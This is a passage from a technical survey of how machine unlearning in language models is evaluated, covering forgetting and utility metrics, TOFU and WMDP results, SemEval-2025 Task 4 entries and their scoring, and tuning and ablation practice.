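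Lee, Kim and Jo repeated the exercise in 2026 with 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models. They objected that the original formulas only penalise rises. Rounding can damage a model's fluency and lower its ROUGE score without removing any knowledge, and the metric still gets full marks. Their version penalises changes in both directions. The overall scores combine faithfulness and robustness:

| Metric | Faithfulness, 2025 | Overall, 2025 | Overall, 2026 |
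|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Extraction strength was the best measure in 2025 and still the best output-based measure in 2026. The truth ratio separates the two groups of trained models very well, but an unlearned model can easily produce a misleading score. Results for membership inference are less settled, with a score for stability under rounding of 0.48 in the first test and 0.92 in the second. The new formula is more lenient, giving 0.67 instead of 0.5 when a score doubles, but that can't explain the whole difference, so the choice of unlearned models probably mattered too.

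Lee, Kim and Jo's own *unlearning depth score*, which tests the model's internal activations, ranked first overall in 2026, at 0.95. They run the original and unlearned models on the same text, copy the unlearned model's activations at one layer into the original model, and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. If it hardly falls, the copied activations still carry the knowledge. They divide this drop by the drop that the reference model's activations cause, and average over the layers that matter. In one example, the drop at the final layer was 0.44 with the unlearned model's activations and 1.71 with the reference's, so unlearning had erased about a quarter of the knowledge there.

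This score can reveal differences that a model's outputs don't show. In a model trained to answer "I don't know", the score averaged 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and other facts, where the model had changed little more than its final answer. So far, the evidence for the score comes from its inventors' tests on one benchmark. The score is capped at 1, so it cannot detect forgetting beyond the reference's level.

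The ranking of metrics may not apply to other kinds of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5 7B, which takes images and text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, scored best overall and ROUGE came second, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was the most faithful.

The 2025 and 2026 rankings also don't test whether a measure detects excessive forgetting, which matters for deletion requests. The faithfulness test includes models that learned the facts and models that never saw them, but none that unlearning made forget far more than the reference. Extraction strength can therefore rank first even though it gives its best possible score to a model that has forgotten far too much. A developer with a deletion request needs to compare the model's extraction strength with the reference's, or add a measure such as privacy leakage that penalises both too little and too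 much forgetting.

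## Measuring what was kept

A model that answers every question with gibberish has lost the forget set along with everything else, so a forgetting score means little without a measure of utility. Because unlearning does the most damage close to the forget set, evaluators test utility in rings around it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses two, a "neighbor set" of related material and a "world set" of general knowledge. Four give a better diagnosis:

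| What the model should keep | Usual test | What a drop usually means | Most likely cause in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close neighbours of the forget set | Harmless questions on the same subject or in the same form | Forgetting has spread past its target | A forgetting term that acts too broadly, or a retain set without neighbours |
| The rest of the retain set | Questions about kept authors or articles, in new wordings | The model has lost what it trained to keep | A forgetting term that outweighs the preserving terms |
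| General knowledge and reasoning | MMLU, or GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | Damage has reached unrelated abilities | Steps or noise that are too large, or a narrow retain set |
| Quality of free text | Open questions, with a second model as judge | The model may know an answer but cannot write it properly | A forgetting term with no sensible target, or a trained refusal that spreads |

The last column is only a first guess, because a high learning rate can cause any of these drops. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) gives some direct evidence about the retain set. It replaced neighbour data in the preserving term with general Wikipedia text, and the score on neighbours fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with ascent plus a retain-set loss, and from 0.616 to 0.603 with a KL penalty. Both drops are in the expected direction but small.

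### TOFU's utility score

Maini and colleagues calculate TOFU's *model utility* from nine scores, three on each of three datasets (the kept authors, real authors and world facts).

- **Probability** is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the right answer. For real authors and world facts, it is the right answer's share of the total probability of several answer options.
- **ROUGE-L recall** is the share of the true answer's words that also appear, in the same order, in the model's reply.
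- **Truth ratio**, R, the same ratio that forget quality uses, enters as max(0, 1 − R), so a ratio of 0.25 becomes a score of 0.75.

The three scores detect different failures. A model's replies can get worse while it still assigns a high probability to the true answer, and then only ROUGE-L falls. ROUGE-L hardly changes if the probability of the true answer falls a long way but remains higher than that of any other answer.

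Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores:

model utility = 9 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉)

Maini and colleagues chose it so that good scores could not hide a very bad one. Take three scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1:

arithmetic mean = (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.63

harmonic mean = 3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) ≈ 0.25

With nine scores, the effect is weaker. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.48. Lowering the 0.1 to 0.01 drops the mean to 0.08. A small change in a score s moves the harmonic mean in proportion to 1/s², so a small change to a score of 0.1 moves the mean 81 times as much as the same change to a score of 0.9.

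The score is therefore useful for detecting collapse, but it doesn't explain smaller declines well. A fall from 0.62 to 0.57 could come from one weak component or from all nine. Even the original Llama 2 7B scores only about 0.62, despite a ROUGE score of 0.98 on the invented authors, so other components must be lowering its score. Results are much easier to interpret when a paper reports all nine numbers.

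### Close neighbours

MMLU covers 57 subjects, so it contains few questions close to any one forget set. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe "boundary" questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, four for each of 25 topics that WMDP covers in each field. These are the biology results for Zephyr 7B, as percentages of correct answers:

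| Model | WMDP biology | All of MMLU | MMLU biology | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |

Guessing scores 25 percent on all four tests, so the fairest comparison uses only the accuracy above 25 percent. By that measure, RMU kept 97 percent of the original model's performance on MMLU and 94 percent on the biology part, but only 30 percent on the boundary questions. SimNPO kept the most on the boundary questions, which seems to be largely because it unlearned the least.

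With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points, far too small to explain RMU's 51-point drop. The quality of the questions is less certain. A human expert checked only the cybersecurity set, and Zephyr's score of 98 percent suggests that the biology questions are easier than their "expert-level" label implies, or that their wording reveals the answers.

A model that scores low on neighbours may still have the knowledge. ELM trains a model to answer as a novice in the forgotten field would. Zephyr with ELM scored 28 percent on the boundary questions without added context, but 93 percent when the prompt began with other boundary questions and their answers. The same context lowered RMU's score from 47 to 25 percent.

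Neighbour tests can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Ling and colleagues compared RMU with RMU-LAT, a variant that adds adversarial training on the activations. RMU-LAT scored slightly higher on ordinary MMLU, at 57.5 percent against 56.4. But when a cue related to biological harm preceded harmless questions, RMU-LAT scored lower, at 42.2 percent against 50.0.

Free-form answers show similar losses. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for "knowledge holes", which are valid questions whose answers are not in the forget set and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly. They took keywords from forget-set texts and had a language model write harmless questions around them. A judge model then scored each reply from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete answer. MT-Bench, a set of general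 open-ended questions, also uses a judge model and a ten-point scale.

| Method | MMLU, before → after (%) | MT-Bench, before → after | Neighbour questions scoring 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent + unrelated answers + retain-set loss | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.7 → 5.1 | 38.5 |
| Ascent + KL penalty | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.7 → 5.5 | 75.2 |
| NPO + retain-set loss | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.7 → 6.0 | 31.7 |
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.3 → 7.0 | 45.7 |

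None of the original models' replies to these neighbour questions scored 1. RMU used a different model and forget set from the other three methods, so its row is not directly comparable. The paper also reports failure rates of 82 to 99 percent on a second set of questions, found by using reinforcement learning to search for prompts that make the unlearned model fail. Those rates show that many such questions exist, but not how often an ordinary user would ask one.

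Repairing the holes was difficult. Fine-tuning the first model in the table on the failed questions with a KL penalty raised its average score on neighbour questions from 3.5 to 7.2, but it also raised the share of harmful replies on the forget set from zero to 90 percent. Ordinary training on the answers raised that share to only 10 percent. The team also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again from the start. Over three rounds, the share of neighbour questions scoring 1 fell from 38.5 to 8.1 percent, rose to 65.2 percent, then fell to 27.6 percent.

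### Why multiple-choice scores stay level

An MMLU evaluation usually compares the probabilities of the four options, takes the most probable one as the model's answer, and ignores every other token. Suppose that after unlearning, a junk token has a probability of 0.99, the correct option B has 0.004, and A, C and D have 0.002 each. MMLU marks the answer correct, although the model would write junk if it replied freely.

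Singh and colleagues found an extreme gap between MMLU and other measures of utility when they used plain gradient ascent to make Phi-3 Mini forget ten famous people. The model's MMLU score fell only from 63.4 to 57.2 percent, but the model answered at most 2 percent of the retain questions correctly, and its general replies were almost always worse than the original model's. They keep MMLU for comparison with older papers but advise against relying on it to measure utility.

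*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods on Llama 3 8B. Methods that push predictions away from the original, such as NPO, did much worse on two free-text tests, GSM8K and instruction following, than their multiple-choice scores suggested. When asked a WMDP question without having to pick an option, the NPO model repeated "@nate". MMLU can also understate how much ability a model kept. DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer looked no better than NPO-type methods on MMLU, but it stayed close to the original model on both free-text tests.

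Training directly on a fixed refusal damaged utility more than DPO did, even with the answer-preservation term. Running DPO briefly first reduced the damage, perhaps because the model then needed to change less under the stricter loss.

### Repetition and win rates

The simplest check on free text is how much it repeats itself. An evaluator counts the pairs of neighbouring words in the model's replies, works out the share f of each distinct pair, and calculates the entropy:

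entropy = −Σ f × log₂ f

Singh and colleagues measure repetition with a weighted average of the entropy of word pairs and word triples. They call the result "repetitiveness", although a higher score means *less* repetition. "Running running running running" contains one distinct pair, so its pair entropy is zero. Eight different pairs that occur once each give an entropy of 3. Random words would score very well, and short replies score low because they contain few pairs, so the measure detects little besides loops.

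A *win rate* covers quality more broadly. The original and unlearned models answer the same general requests, and a judge model scores both replies:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

With 20 wins, 40 ties and 40 losses, the unlearned model's win rate is 0.40. The first five rows below come from the test on historical facts with Llama 3.2 3B, and the last three from the test on famous people with Phi-3 Mini:

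| Model | MMLU (%) | Entropy score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 59.6 | 637 | 0.50 |
| Ascent + retain-set loss | 57.5 | 442 | 0.22 |
| SimNPO | 57.7 | 101 | 0.10 |
| RMU | 49.6 | 618 | 0.37 |
| JensUn | 57.7 | 625 | 0.48 |
| Original Phi-3 | 63.4 | 708 | 0.50 |
| Plain ascent | 57.2 | 69 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 61.9 | 722 | 0.20 |

SimNPO and JensUn had the same MMLU score, but SimNPO's replies were highly repetitive and lost most comparisons. DPO's text on the second test was slightly more varied than the original model's, but the judge still preferred the original by a wide margin, so an evaluator needs both measures.

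The win rate measures how often the unlearned model's replies are worse, but not by how much. If the judge gave every original reply an 8 and every unlearned reply a 7, the win rate would be zero despite the small loss in quality. Average scores on a fixed scale, as in MT-Bench, are therefore a useful supplement. Win rates slightly above 0.5, such as the 0.53 JensUn reached after longer training, probably reflect noise or the judge's preferences, since unlearning is not expected to improve a model's general replies.

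### Original model or retrained reference

Utility scores need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose a hospital's model answers 70 percent of questions about a rare disease correctly, and a model retrained without one patient group's records answers 66 percent correctly. An unlearned model that scores 66 percent has lost four points compared with the original but none compared with the retrained model. If it scores 70 percent, it matches the original, but it may still be influenced by the records it was supposed to forget.

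For deletion requests, the retrained reference is therefore the better baseline close to the forget set. Further away, the two baselines should nearly agree if the forget set is small, and using the original model takes much less compute. For hazardous knowledge there is usually no retrained reference, so the original model has to be the baseline for every ring, excluding the forgotten questions.

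TOFU and MUSE complicate the choice of baseline because their original models were already fine-tuned on each benchmark's data. Fan, Wang and colleagues found that this fine-tuning alone substantially lowers scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. An unlearned model can therefore match the original model's IFEval score and still score clearly below the public model before fine-tuning.

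A score above the baseline needs an explanation too. In three of Ko and colleagues' four experiments, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose after unlearning. TruthfulQA was also the retain set in those runs, so the gain probably comes from training on the test questions.

Evaluators should also rescore the baseline with their own code. The original Zephyr's MMLU score is 58.1 in Li and colleagues' paper, 58.5 in Ko and colleagues' and 58.7 in Diamant and colleagues', while RMU lowers the score by only about one point within each paper. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports two silent bugs that had changed every behavioural result in an earlier version of its evaluation.

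### Side effects that few papers measure

**Calibration** is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. An evaluator can measure it with the *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For example, a model might be 90 percent confident in 60 answers and get 80 percent of them right, and be 60 percent confident in 40 others and get 50 percent right. Both gaps are 10 percentage points, so the error is 0.10. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) found an error of 0.144 for Qwen3.5 27B and reduced it to 0.062 by rescaling the model's probabilities. The paper needed reliable confidence estimates to decide which facts a model knew. It did not test whether unlearning disturbs calibration, though the measurement would be easy to repeat after unlearning.

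Unlearning can push the probability of right answers on the forgotten topic too low. *Compared to What?* tested unlearned models against a model that had never learned the facts. The unlearned models gave the right answers much lower probabilities, which exceeded the never-taught model's in only 10 to 17 percent of random pairings.

**Other languages** can be badly damaged in one model even when an English-only test of another model shows no damage. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) taught two models facts about 40 invented people in five languages, then applied gradient ascent, with and without a retain-set loss, using only English data. Llama 2 7B kept nearly all its retain-set answers. Qwen2 7B scored zero on the retain set in English, German and Russian and almost zero in Korean, but 0.86 in Chinese.

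Qwen2 had started answering in Chinese regardless of the question's language. Hwang and colleagues measured this by splitting replies into short overlapping fragments and counting those in the wrong language. The share was 100 percent for Qwen2 on English questions and below 1 percent for Llama 2. A Chinese answer cannot match an English one word for word, so Qwen2's scores of zero on the retain set overstate how much knowledge it lost, although the model is still useless to an English speaker. Forgetting is also uneven across languages. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts about TOFU's authors in Turkish. Unlearning in English lowered its score on Turkish questions by 55 points, while unlearning in Russian lowered it by 16.

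**Instruction-following** is easy to test automatically with IFEval, whose prompts set checkable limits on length, keywords and format. *RapidUn* (2025) found that unlearning can lower Llama 3 8B's score, most of all when a reply has to satisfy every instruction in the prompt exactly. Under that rule, one missed instruction fails the whole prompt, so small declines add up. If a model follows each instruction 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it satisfies all the instructions in a three-instruction prompt about 73 percent of the time. At 80 percent per instruction, that falls to about 51 percent.

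Unlearning can make a model **refuse** harmless requests or comply with harmful ones, so evaluators need a test set for each. For models that take images and text, *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as damage when the unlearned model refuses a harmless question that the original model answered correctly. Complying with harmful requests is the more dangerous failure. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used unlearning to remove refusals on one topic, and found that the models also refused less often on unrelated topics.

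## Ranking combinations on both counts

Often one combined objective leads to more forgetting while another preserves more of the model's performance, so a developer needs a rule for choosing between them. Suppose the retrained reference scores 1 on every measure, and accuracy is scored as a fraction of the reference's. Method A scores 0.8 for forgetting, 0.95 for accuracy on the retain set and 0.90 for accuracy on test data. Method B scores 0.7 for forgetting and 0.99 for accuracy on both. Either method can rank higher, depending on the rule.

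### Trade-off curves and equal utility

A developer needs no rule when one method *dominates* another, meaning it does at least as well on every count and better on at least one. If method C scores 0.65, 0.97 and 0.95, B dominates it and the developer can discard C. Neither A nor B dominates the other.

A trade-off curve gives more information than a single point. The developer runs each method at several strengths, such as different weights on the forgetting term, and plots forgetting against utility. If one method's curve lies above another's, it forgets more at every level of utility. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much utility the developer is willing to lose. Drawing the curves takes many runs, and most papers report only one setting per method.

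Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, propose a cheaper comparison at equal utility. They mix the weights from before and after unlearning:

mixed model = (1 − α) × original model + α × unlearned model

As α falls from 1 to 0, the mixed model recovers both the performance that unlearning damaged and the knowledge it removed. Choosing α separately for each method makes all the mixed models perform equally well on data outside the forget set, so the methods can be compared by how much of the forget set remains in each model. In the paper's example, gradient ascent removed more than NPO but also did more damage, so the raw scores didn't show which method was better. Once the mixed models performed equally well on the other data, NPO had removed more.

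Mixing is only one way to limit the damage a method does, though. A developer who found ascent too destructive would more likely lower its weight or learning rate, which could produce a better model than mixing. Wang and colleagues found that careful tuning made some variants of ascent competitive with newer methods. The calibration also equalises only one measure of retention, so two models that match on it may still differ in general knowledge or fluency.

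### Averages and products

Many papers on image classifiers report an *average gap*, the mean absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget, retain and test sets. Suppose the retrained model scores 85, 99 and 96 percent on these sets. An unlearned model that scores 90, 98 and 94 percent has gaps of 5, 1 and 2 points, and one that scores 85, 94 and 93 percent has gaps of 0, 5 and 3. Both average 2.7, although the first has forgotten too little and the second has lost utility. The average gap also gets worse if the unlearned model is more accurate than the retrained one on test data.

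Triantafillou and colleagues list two related scores. The Adaptive Unlearning Score combines accuracy on the forget set with the loss of test accuracy relative to the original model, and the "Tug of War" score combines the gaps on all three sets. They see no clear reason to prefer any of these in general. For the 2023 NeurIPS competition, they used a product:

final score = forgetting score × (retain accuracy ÷ reference's retain accuracy) × (test accuracy ÷ reference's test accuracy)

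Method A gets 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.684 and method B gets 0.7 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.686, so B wins narrowly. Other reasonable rules reverse the order:

| Rule | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.684 | 0.686 | B |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.883 | 0.893 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 0.879 | 0.870 | A |
| Forgetting × average of the two accuracy ratios | 0.740 | 0.693 | A |
| Lowest of the three scores | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |

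The product counts utility twice, once for each accuracy ratio, which helps B. Averaging the two ratios first counts utility once and ranks A higher. The harmonic mean and the minimum also rank A higher, because B's forgetting score of 0.7 is the lowest score in the comparison.

Under the product, better forgetting can still offset large losses of utility. The competition's forgetting score doubles when every image improves by one bin, which is a fall of 0.5 in ε. Both accuracies could then drop to 71 percent of the reference's with almost no change in the final score, since 2 × 0.71 × 0.71 is about 1. The formula also has no cap, so a model that beats the retrained reference on accuracy earns a small bonus. Speed doesn't affect the score, so an entry that used nearly all of the permitted time scored the same as an equally good one that took a tenth of it.

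### SemEval-2025 Task 4

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in language processing. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, describe its competition on unlearning, which drew more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. The organisers fine-tuned two versions of the open model OLMo, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, until they had memorised 1,387 short documents. These came in three subtasks:

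- short stories that a language model had written
- invented biographies with fake Social Security numbers, phone numbers, and email and home addresses
- real biographies from Wikipedia.

The model had to forget about half of the documents in each subtask and retain the rest. This makes the task harder than TOFU, where the forget set is at most a tenth of the data. For each document, the model had to complete a passage, which the organisers scored with ROUGE-L, and answer questions, which they scored by exact match.

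Three subtasks, two kinds of test and two sets of documents give 12 scores. The organisers subtracted the forget-set scores from 1 so that higher was always better, and took the harmonic mean of all 12 as the *task aggregate*. They also ran a membership inference attack and converted its AUC to a score:

membership score = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

The final score is the unweighted average of the task aggregate, the membership score and accuracy on MMLU. For the 7B model, the organisers rejected any entry with MMLU accuracy of 0.371 or less, which is 75 percent of the original model's 0.494. They set no minimum for the 1B model because its accuracy was close to random guessing even before unlearning.

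Teams tuned their methods on released documents and then submitted code, which the organisers ran on documents the teams had never seen. A team that had those documents in advance could have trained a new model on the retain set alone.

### Three entries, from objective to score

The team NEKO used the simplest objective of the three. Lai and Chen (2025), in *NEKO at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, combined gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the 1B model:

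loss = −0.2 × forget-set loss + 1 × KL penalty

Although the penalty had five times the weight of the ascent term, the task aggregate was 0.0. The membership score was 0.824 and MMLU accuracy 0.229, so the final score was (0 + 0.824 + 0.229)/3 = 0.351, which put the team 15th of 24. Lai and Chen conclude that the system forgot well but lost utility. That is plausible, because ascent with a KL penalty also ruined the retain-set scores in the organisers' own tests. But the task aggregate is a harmonic mean of 12 scores, so a single zero is enough to make it zero, and they don't report which scores were zero. The MMLU result is weak evidence either way, since the best 1B entry scored only 0.242.

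ZJUKLAB, which came second on the 7B model, used a gentler forgetting term and both preserving terms. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, minimised

loss = a × NPO loss + b × retain-set loss + c × KL penalty

They trained two models with different loss weights and batch sizes. The first forgot too much and the second too little, so they merged the two. Both runs used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. The merging method, TIES, drops the smallest changes from each model, picks the dominant direction of change for each remaining weight, and averages only the changes in that direction.

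| Model | a, b, c | Task aggregate | AUC | Membership score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, own test | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.968 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.431 | 0.481 |
| Second, own test | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.659 | 0.818 | 0.364 | 0.491 | 0.504 |
| Merged, own test | – | 0.939 | 0.501 | 0.997 | 0.480 | 0.806 |
| Merged, official test | – | 0.944 | – | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |

The merged model's membership score was almost perfect in the team's own test and almost zero in the official one. Xu and colleagues suspect differences between the two sets of documents. Another likely cause is that they compared five merging methods and several settings on the released documents, and an AUC halfway between 0.022 and 0.818 can easily shift when the data change. The official score of 0.048 can mean an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024. The organisers interpret it as a sign that the model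 still held the information it was meant to forget, which would fit 0.976. An AUC of 0.024, which would mean the model forgot too much, seems more likely, because the model did almost perfectly on the forget-set tests and the team's first model had nearly the same membership score from forgetting too much.

The winning team, AILS-NTUA, used gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set plus a retain-set loss), which had scored zero on the task aggregate as a baseline. In *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) changed the order and mix of the training data. They split the forget set into groups of 32 examples and unlearned one group at a time, with five passes over each. Every batch had one forget example and seven retain examples. They also trained with LoRA, at a learning rate of 0.00001.

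Their formula gives the average loss on each set equal weight. But they placed one example on each of eight GPUs, and if the software averaged the eight gradients, the retain-set loss had seven times the weight of the forgetting term. Anyone who copies the recipe on a single GPU would need to check which weighting their code uses.

These are the official results for the 7B model, including some entries that the cut-off excluded:

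| System | Final score | Task aggregate | Membership score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA (1st) | 0.706 | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 |
| ZJUKLAB (2nd) | 0.487 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 |
| YNU (3rd) | 0.470 | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus (4th) | 0.376 | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.711 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 |
| Ascent baseline | 0.394 | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 |
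| Ascent + KL baseline | 0.395 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.269 |
| Gradient difference baseline | 0.243 | 0 | 0.382 | 0.348 |
| NPO baseline | 0.188 | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 |

### What the aggregate rewarded

AILS-NTUA beat ZJUKLAB by 0.219 because of its membership score. That score added 0.266 to its margin, while its lower task aggregate and MMLU scores subtracted 0.039 and 0.009. On the task aggregate alone, ZJUKLAB would have come first of the four ranked teams in the table and AILS-NTUA third. If the organisers had multiplied the three components instead of averaging them, AILS-NTUA would still have won, but ZJUKLAB would have dropped to fourth.

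The winner's weakness is clearer in the breakdown of its 12 scores. AILS-NTUA scored only 0.493 and 0.556 for completing passages from the stories and real biographies it was supposed to keep, while ZJUKLAB apparently scored 0.896 and 0.749. The organisers' table lists those last two figures under YNU, but the rows for ZJUKLAB and YNU seem to have been swapped. The 12 scores in the YNU row have a harmonic mean of 0.944, which is ZJUKLAB's official result, and those in the ZJUKLAB row have a harmonic mean of 0.834, which is YNU's.

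MMLU had little influence on the ranking of entries that passed the cut-off. It could change the final score by only 0.041 between the cut-off of 0.371 and the original model's 0.494, while the membership score could change it by 0.333. The components of an average affect a ranking equally only if they vary by similar amounts. The cut-off was also more lenient than it looks, because a model at 0.371 has lost half of the original's accuracy above chance.

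Without the cut-off, the aggregate would have ranked badly damaged models highly. Plain gradient ascent scored 0.394, more than the fourth-placed team, because a collapsed model does well against membership inference. The team SHA256 would have won with 0.711. Its method applied gradient difference to the model's first five layers, and *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports a 46 percent fall in MMLU accuracy. The same team came second on the 1B model, where MMLU couldn't show this kind of damage.

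In *NeuroReset*, Bhavankar, Sevalia and colleagues describe another system that might have ranked higher without the cut-off. It used ascent on the forget set, then ordinary training on the retain set. It scored 0.420 on the 7B model, higher than the fourth-place system, but received only an honorary mention.

Premptis and colleagues also trained something close to a retrained reference, by fine-tuning the public OLMo model on the retain documents alone. Its task aggregate was 0.844, well below ZJUKLAB's 0.944. The invented biographies all follow the same template, so the reference completed many of them partly correctly without having seen them. It also answered about a fifth of the questions about the people in them, because every email address has the form first name, underscore, last name. The task aggregate counted these reasonable guesses as failures to forget. (The reference isn't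 a perfect one, because OLMo had seen the Wikipedia biographies in pretraining, but it answered fewer than 3 percent of the questions about them.)

If the reference had kept the original model's MMLU accuracy, its final score would have been about 0.745. ZJUKLAB's merged model scored 0.806 in the team's own test, but when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, the merged model repeated the digit 6. Xu and colleagues found that its score on 50 such common-knowledge questions fell from 0.88 to 0.35, while its MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

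The winner had a similar problem. Its model often answered forget-set and general questions with a repeated number. Premptis and colleagues found that training on one example at a time fixed nearly all the broken replies they looked at and raised MMLU accuracy to 0.519. This version was too slow to submit. Its lower membership score would also have given it a worse final score on the released documents, about 0.695 compared with 0.751 for their best ordinary version. A developer who wanted a usable model would probably prefer the slow version.

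The aggregate did at least penalise recall of the forget set, loss of the retain set, and making the forgotten documents stand out. It would have been more useful if it had included a test of free-text replies and used the reference's scores as targets instead of zero recall.

### Equal tuning and repeated runs

A ranking also depends on how hard each team worked on its method, so the NeurIPS organisers tuned older methods extensively before comparing them with the competition entries. Li and colleagues used published settings in *MUBox*, so their results show how well each method works without further tuning, but not which method is best.

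Each method should get the same number of trials and the same selection rule, so that the methods are compared at their best. The count should include the trials a team ran while developing its method, although papers seldom report them. Published settings are sometimes hard to reproduce. Li and colleagues examined 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers and found code for 28, of which 12 came with full instructions.

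Small changes in settings can matter more than the choice of objective. Premptis and colleagues got an average final score of 0.467 using gradient difference with four passes per group of forget examples. A fifth pass raised the score to 0.721, and seven passes lowered it to 0.653. Most of the variation came from the membership score. The attack's AUC was 0.94 at four passes, which means too little forgetting, and 0.29 at seven, which means too much. A comparison that fixed four passes for every method would have made gradient difference look mediocre.

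They ran each setting with three random seeds, which shows how large a difference has to be before it means much:

| What the team trained | Passes per group | Final score, mean ± spread over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 | 0.721 ± 0.041 |
| LoRA, applied to more of the model | 5 | 0.751 ± 0.017 |
| Last 8 layers | 5 | 0.655 ± 0.091 |
| Last 8 layers | 6 | 0.712 ± 0.054 |

The gap of 0.009 between the first and last rows is much smaller than the spread, so it doesn't show which is better. A different seed could also produce a lead as large as ZJUKLAB's official 0.017 over YNU, but not one as large as AILS-NTUA's 0.219.

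Repeated attempts also inflate scores. The SemEval organisers accepted up to five versions from each team and kept the best one that passed the checks. If a team's five versions were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best would score on average almost 0.05 above their true level. A team that submitted only one version did not get this benefit.

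### Several forget sets

Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't show how the results would change with other data. In the NeurIPS competition, the hardest images to unlearn were largely different for Sebastian and Forget, the two entries with the highest forgetting scores. A forget set with more of the images that were hard for one of them could therefore reverse their order. Some images were hard for all 12 methods that Triantafillou and colleagues compared, so a forget set full of those would make every method look worse.

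*MUBox* deliberately includes easy and hard cases. Its forget sets include random images, whole classes, the images with the lowest loss under the original model, those with the highest loss, and poisoned images. Li and colleagues found that no method, including the competition entries, worked consistently across these scenarios. A developer who expects only one kind of request can reasonably test only that kind, but should use several forget sets and report the worst result as well as the average.

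### Removing one term at a time

A good final score doesn't show which parts of a combined objective produced it. An *ablation* removes one part and measures what changes. For the ZJUKLAB objective, that would mean testing one version without the NPO loss, one without the retain-set loss and one without the KL penalty. Xu and colleagues compare the training loss of the full objective with that of NPO alone, but they don't give final scores for versions that drop just one of the two preserving terms, so we can't tell whether their system needed both.

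Each reduced version needs its own tuning. Removing the KL penalty also reduces the total weight on preservation, so the old learning rate may be too high. The result would then look like evidence for the KL penalty, even though a larger weight on the retain-set loss might have worked as well. Removing one term at a time can also make useful terms look unnecessary. If the retain-set loss and the KL penalty can substitute for each other, removing either one changes little, and only removing both would show that they matter. An objective with a forgetting term, two preserving terms and weight noise has 16 possible combinations, including the original model, which is manageable for a small model.

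The early experiments by Premptis and colleagues show how hard it is to isolate one cause. All of these runs used groups of 32 forget examples and the same learning rate:

| Retain examples per forget example | Batch size | Passes per group | LoRA scaling | Task aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 32 | 0.234 |
| 3 | 16 | 3 | 32 | 0.477 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 32 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 | 32 | 0.000 |
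| 3 | 32 | 3 | 64 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 64 | 0.926 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 64 | 0.903 |

Going from one retain example to three doubled the score, which supports the team's view that a larger share of retain data helps. Going from three to seven made almost no difference. The biggest gain came from cutting the batch size from 32 to 8, but that also gave the model four times as many updates. Separating the two effects would require keeping the number of updates constant. These were also single runs on a small set of documents, so they are more useful for planning further tests than as results.

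### Fixing the settings before the final test

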